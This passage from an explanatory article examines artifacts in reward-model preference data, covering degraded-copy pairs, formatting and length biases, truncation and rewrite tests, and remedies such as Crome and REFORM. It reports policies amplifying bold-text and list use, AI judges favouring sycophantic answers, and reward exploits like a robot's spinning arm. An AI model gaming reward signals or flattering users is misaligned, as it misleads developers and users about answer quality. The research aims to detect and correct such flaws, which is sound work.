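| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% |

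Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting answers that score two standard deviations below the mean. But results change little between that point and the mean, so avoiding the extremes seems to matter more than choosing an exact point. Their practical version rejects the worst of five random samples. If scores follow a bell curve, that answer is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range where results change little.

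Their explanation is that the score gap between the best and worst answers grows with the number of samples, roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ (where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation), until the loss saturates. This explanation is incomplete, because the reward model's scores never enter the DPO loss and every pair starts with a margin of 0. The loss saturates later, if the model finds the pairs easy to separate. Their training curves support this, since pairs of the best and worst answers reached the lowest loss but not the best win rate. The worst of 400 answers may also have a defect that the model hardly ever produces, such as broken formatting. Learning to avoid that defect would do little to improve ordinary answers, which is a coverage problem.

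The quality gap that works best when a reward model selects the two responses may not work best when one response is a deliberately degraded copy of the other. Changing a dose can make a summary dangerous while leaving its style almost identical, so two responses can differ greatly in quality and still be hard to tell apart. A practical test is to train on pairs with different degrees of degradation and compare the resulting policies, since neither low loss nor high accuracy on the pairs identifies the best one.

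A model can learn to reject answers with an obvious defect and still produce that defect more often. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired answers that fell into repetitive loops with repaired versions, in which a larger model had replaced the loop with new text. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the repaired answers with SFT, then used DPO to train it to prefer them to the repetitive ones. DPO lowered the probability the model gave to the repetitive answers from 0.92 to 0.60, but the repetition rate in the model's own text rose from 0.37 to 0.56. The repaired answers also became less likely, as their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) rose from 3.52 to 3.87. The experiment didn't vary how repetitive the rejected answers were, so it can't show what size of gap between preferred and rejected answers works best.

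## Testing for artifacts and correcting them

High accuracy on new manufactured pairs doesn't show that a reward model has learned quality, because the new pairs contain the same artifacts as the training pairs. Five other tests are more informative. The first three need only the pairs, so a developer can run them before training anything.

| Test | Assumption it tests | What can still be wrong after a pass |
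|---|---|---|
| People label a sample | Ordering (and source, if they also check the original) | The pairs may be full of artifacts |
| Predict the label from style | Isolation | Rare artifacts, or ones nobody measured |
| Predict the label from part of the response | Isolation | Artifacts in the part that contains the defect |
| Apply harmless rewrites | Isolation, in the trained reward model | The model may ignore real errors too |
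| Evaluate on natural failures | Coverage | Failures that people haven't noticed, or that only a new policy will produce |

### Asking people about a sample

Reviewers should see the original and the degraded version in random order, without knowing which is which, and should be able to call a tie, since a failed edit often leaves two equally good answers. They should also check the original on its own, because a comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share, such as the wrong dose in two summaries.

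A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If reviewers disagree with 5 of 100 labels, the true share of wrong labels could be as high as about 11%, and with no disagreements it could be nearly 4%. But the test is cheap for everyday text. In most of their studies for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers $1 per judgment. At that rate, three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost about $300.

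Reviewers can also miss a subtle defect, so it helps to show a second group exactly what changed and ask whether it matters. McAleese and colleagues did this when they told contractors where the bug was.

### Predicting the label from style

The next test is to train a small classifier on features such as length, headings, bold text and opening phrases, then see how often it picks the chosen item in new pairs. For a single feature, the accuracy formula given earlier is enough. A score above 50% is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove there is an artifact. For example, an answer can be short because something is missing from it.

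A score near 50% doesn't prove safety either. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few biased pairs. They made these by stripping the formatting from an answer and labeling the original as better, so the construction labels depended on formatting alone. The table shows how often reward models trained on the resulting data preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that were otherwise identical.

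| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Because the formatting differs in only 0.7% of pairs, it would predict the label across the whole dataset with only about 0.5035 accuracy. A developer should therefore also check separately the pairs in which one item has the feature and the other doesn't. Here, the chosen item had the feature in every such pair. The same number of biased pairs would probably do less damage in an ordinary dataset, where other pairs would contradict them.

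Zhang and colleagues found that training a policy with DPO worsened the bias, increasing the use of bold text and lists even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. The increase was larger with PPO and with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new answers from the model during training. Both methods keep exploring, so they reach the easy gain in reward from formatting sooner.

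### Predicting the label from part of the response

If a reward model does just as well when trained on only the first half of every answer, the first half must contain whatever a model learns from the full pairs. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each training pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on the shortened answers. The table gives the models' accuracy on the full answers in RewardBench.

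| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole, including in the SHP data, so the effect isn't limited to text from language models. Results in some categories changed much more than the totals. With the first 40% of the Skywork answers, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on chat. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on the first tenth of each answer averaged 70.5%, compared with 88% for full answers.

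Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from human values. But a preference signal early in a response may also reflect real quality. For example, when the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, a wrong answer is often wrong in its first sentence. A truncation test can't show whether an early signal comes from real quality or a habitual opening phrase.

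The test is much more precise for edited copies, because the developer knows where the defect is. Suppose a language model rewrites a hospital summary and changes the warfarin dose. If the developer deletes the sentence with the dose from both versions, the remaining text should not reveal which is the original. If a classifier can still identify the original, the rewriting left traces elsewhere. Hiding the prompt or image, as in the earlier mDPO experiment, is a useful variant.

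### Rewriting without changing the quality

A trained reward model should keep its ranking of two answers when both change in a way that doesn't affect which is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code.

RewardBench's math pairs contain a formatting artifact. In every pair, the correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of a leading reward model dropped from over 95% to 73%, so much of its apparent skill at math had come from the formatting.

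Bharadwaj and colleagues instead change one feature in one of the answers. They study length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, so any changes that GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites should appear in both. The same method could improve construction labels. A developer could degrade a summary, have a model restore the missing facts, check the restored version against the original, and use it as the chosen item.

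Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people which rewrite they preferred. The models they tested chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Without the human preferences, the models' choice of lists would have looked like a severe bias. The target should therefore be the rate at which people prefer the feature, which may be far from 50%.

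Passing these tests shows only that a reward model is stable under the changes tried. A model that gave every answer nearly the same score would also be insensitive to typos, so a reward model also has to pass a test on real errors.

### Evaluating on natural failures

The best test set consists of human comparisons between answers from the policy the developer plans to train. The Sudoku experiment showed that manufactured errors can't replace it.

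Public benchmarks are a weaker substitute. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert, 2025) uses new prompts from people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, but their scores on it correlate strongly with how useful they are for selecting answers and training policies.

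It also matters who labels the benchmark. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had 26 reward models pick the best of 32 answers and compared the results with the models' scores on several benchmarks. Versions of its own benchmark labeled by GPT-4o tracked those results less well than the version labeled by humans.

Even a good test set contains only behavior that existed when people collected the set, so after training, someone still has to check the policy's highest-scoring outputs for exploits like the reaching robot's spinning arm.

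### A repair that pushes in one direction

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases they had found. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a particular feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

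| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement rose for lists and sycophancy, as expected from the design. The answer with the feature is the rejected one in every manufactured pair, so the reward model learns to always penalize the feature. Before the repair, the model's preference for lists matched people's, and its preference for sycophantic answers was already lower than theirs, so lowering both moved it further from people's preferences. A developer should therefore measure the direction of a bias before correcting it.

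### How Crome works

Both of these approaches need a list of suspicious features. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, asks instead for a list of the features that matter, on the theory that there are fewer of them. It starts with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs:

1. Name the attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the question and both answers and lists five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness.
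2. Change one at a time. For each attribute, Gemini writes a worse version of the chosen answer and a better version of the rejected one. Crome labels the original as better than its degraded copy, and the improved copy as better than its original.
3. Add ties. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, places them under an unrelated question and labels them equally good.
4. Filter. A reward model trained on the original data predicts each label. Crome drops the pairs it already gets nearly right, those where its predicted probability is within 0.2 of the target.
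5. Train a new reward model on the original and remaining pairs, about 3.5 times as many as at the start.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models based on Gemma 2 9B. The pairwise version takes both answers as input and picks one, while the scoring version is a Bradley–Terry reward model.

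| Version | Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Scoring | Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Scoring | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Scoring | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

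Across three base models and both versions, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

The robustness results are stronger evidence against artifacts. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, the pairwise Gemma model scored 72.7% with Crome, 64.7% with RRM and 60.0% with ordinary training, and Crome did best on 21 of 23 changes. Crome was slightly less accurate than both alternatives on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0%, against 75.2% for RRM). Lower accuracy is expected there if Crome had stopped using features that predict UltraFeedback's labels but not quality. Srivastava and colleagues evaluated the reward models on RewardBench and reWordBench, but not on the harder RewardBench 2.

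They also used the reward models to choose among several answers to harmful requests. With two answers to choose from, the ordinary reward model picked a harmful one 32.8% of the time and Crome 32.2%. With 32 answers, the figures rose to 42.1% and 39.4%, a smaller increase for Crome. Crome evidently still scores some harmful answers above harmless ones.

### Testing Crome's premises

Crome relies on a language model, Gemini, to identify which qualities matter in an answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. Including format is reasonable because the user asked for a table. But Crome then trains the reward model to score answers partly on format, which other methods try to neutralize, and whether that is right depends on Gemini's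 judgment of each question.

The language model that writes the attributes and edits makes a large difference to Crome's results. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the method's strength comes from its causal approach rather than the model's knowledge. The remaining lead supports the approach, but more than half of the lead disappeared with the weaker model.

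The same example shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about deforestation, which also made the copy less complete and much shorter. The copy that is supposed to be less concise is much longer, so the two partly balance each other on length, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

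The deleted example, which remains in the chosen answer, was also wrong. It says cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. Crome therefore labels an answer with a false statement as better than a copy without it. More careful editing would not fix this, because the source assumption itself fails.

The theory behind Crome doesn't cover these side effects, because its main theorem assumes that changing a quality attribute leaves all the irrelevant features unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues add the ties because real edits also change irrelevant features.

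Do ties under an unrelated question teach the right lesson? Consider again the reward model that gives 0.98 points for correctness and 4.39 for a formatting mark. Suppose it multiplies the total by the answer's relevance, $g(x,y)$:

$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\,\big[0.98\,c(y) + 4.39\,m(y)\big],$$

where $c$ and $m$ are 1 if the answer is correct or has the mark, and 0 otherwise. Under an unrelated question $g$ is 0, so both answers score 0 and the tie loss is as low as it can be. Under the original question $g$ is 1, and the reward model favors the mark as strongly as before. Srivastava and colleagues' own explanation allows for this, since they write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

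In practice a network may not separate the two situations cleanly, and learning to ignore bullet points under one question may carry over to others. The experiments suggest that this happens to some extent, because every version of Crome with ties outperformed the version without them. But the best version on reWordBench used a different kind of tie. A language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the rewrite was tied with the chosen answer under the original question. This directly penalizes a preference for style, though it depends on the language model matching the content exactly.

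The filter can also raise the share of wrong labels. A failed edit leaves two equally good answers. The baseline reward model is likely to be uncertain about such a pair, so the filter tends to keep it. Crome keeps a little under a quarter of its candidates. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 edited pairs had the wrong label and the filter kept all 50, the share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to about 22%. This is the worst case, but it is a good reason to have people label a sample after filtering rather than before.

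### What other remedies cost and reach

Crome needs around 600,000 edits for 60,000 original pairs. Deleting suspicious pairs takes almost no work by comparison, but it can discard a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists, which was 57% of their dataset. The reward model's preference for both formats fell to about 50%, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on Chat Hard and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Filtering also requires knowing which pairs carry the artifact, which is why it barely reduced Olmo 3's sycophancy.

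Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping the data and giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and the format output captures what is left. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while Chat Hard accuracy rose slightly to 72.8%. The method takes little effort to apply to anything a program can count, but it can't easily handle vagueness or flattery.

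Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores doesn't require naming the feature that needs correcting. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Chat Hard, this training cut the accuracy lost to harmless rewrites from 16.6 points to 8.7. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the unchanged pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. In the safety category, the gap shrank even though accuracy fell on both sets of pairs, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

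Relabeling with an AI judge is also cheap and can correct a weak ordering, as it did for some of RLCD's pairs, but it does little to improve isolation. If 90% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones have a heading, and a perfect judge reverses 5% of the labels regardless of headings, the difference shrinks from 80 points to 72. The judge may also add its own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges from 2024 and 2025 preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Pooling answers from several generators changes the answers, so it can dilute an artifact that relabeling would leave in place.

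Adversarial search looks for the reward model's mistakes directly. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses two policies, one trained on the preference data and one trained on the same data with its labels reversed. As the first policy writes an answer, REFORM selects from its most likely next tokens ones that lower the reward, with a second term to keep the text fluent, to produce a good answer that the reward model scores badly. With the second policy, it selects tokens that raise the reward, to produce a bad answer with a high score. REFORM then adds the answers that the reward model scored wrongly to the training data, with the intended labels, and trains a new reward model.

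REFORM does this for only 5% of the training pairs. It needs no list of attributes or larger language model, but it has to run the reward model at every token. On two safety datasets, it made reward models more robust on average to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same.

These are construction labels again, because the label depends on which policy wrote the answer. Steering a good policy toward low rewards may produce an answer that deserves a low reward, and training would then teach the reward model to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini to check how often the generated answers were as intended, but trained on the answers directly. They suggest having people label the answers before training. That seems a good use of a small labeling budget, since each label would reveal either a mistake in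 the reward model or a failure of the search.
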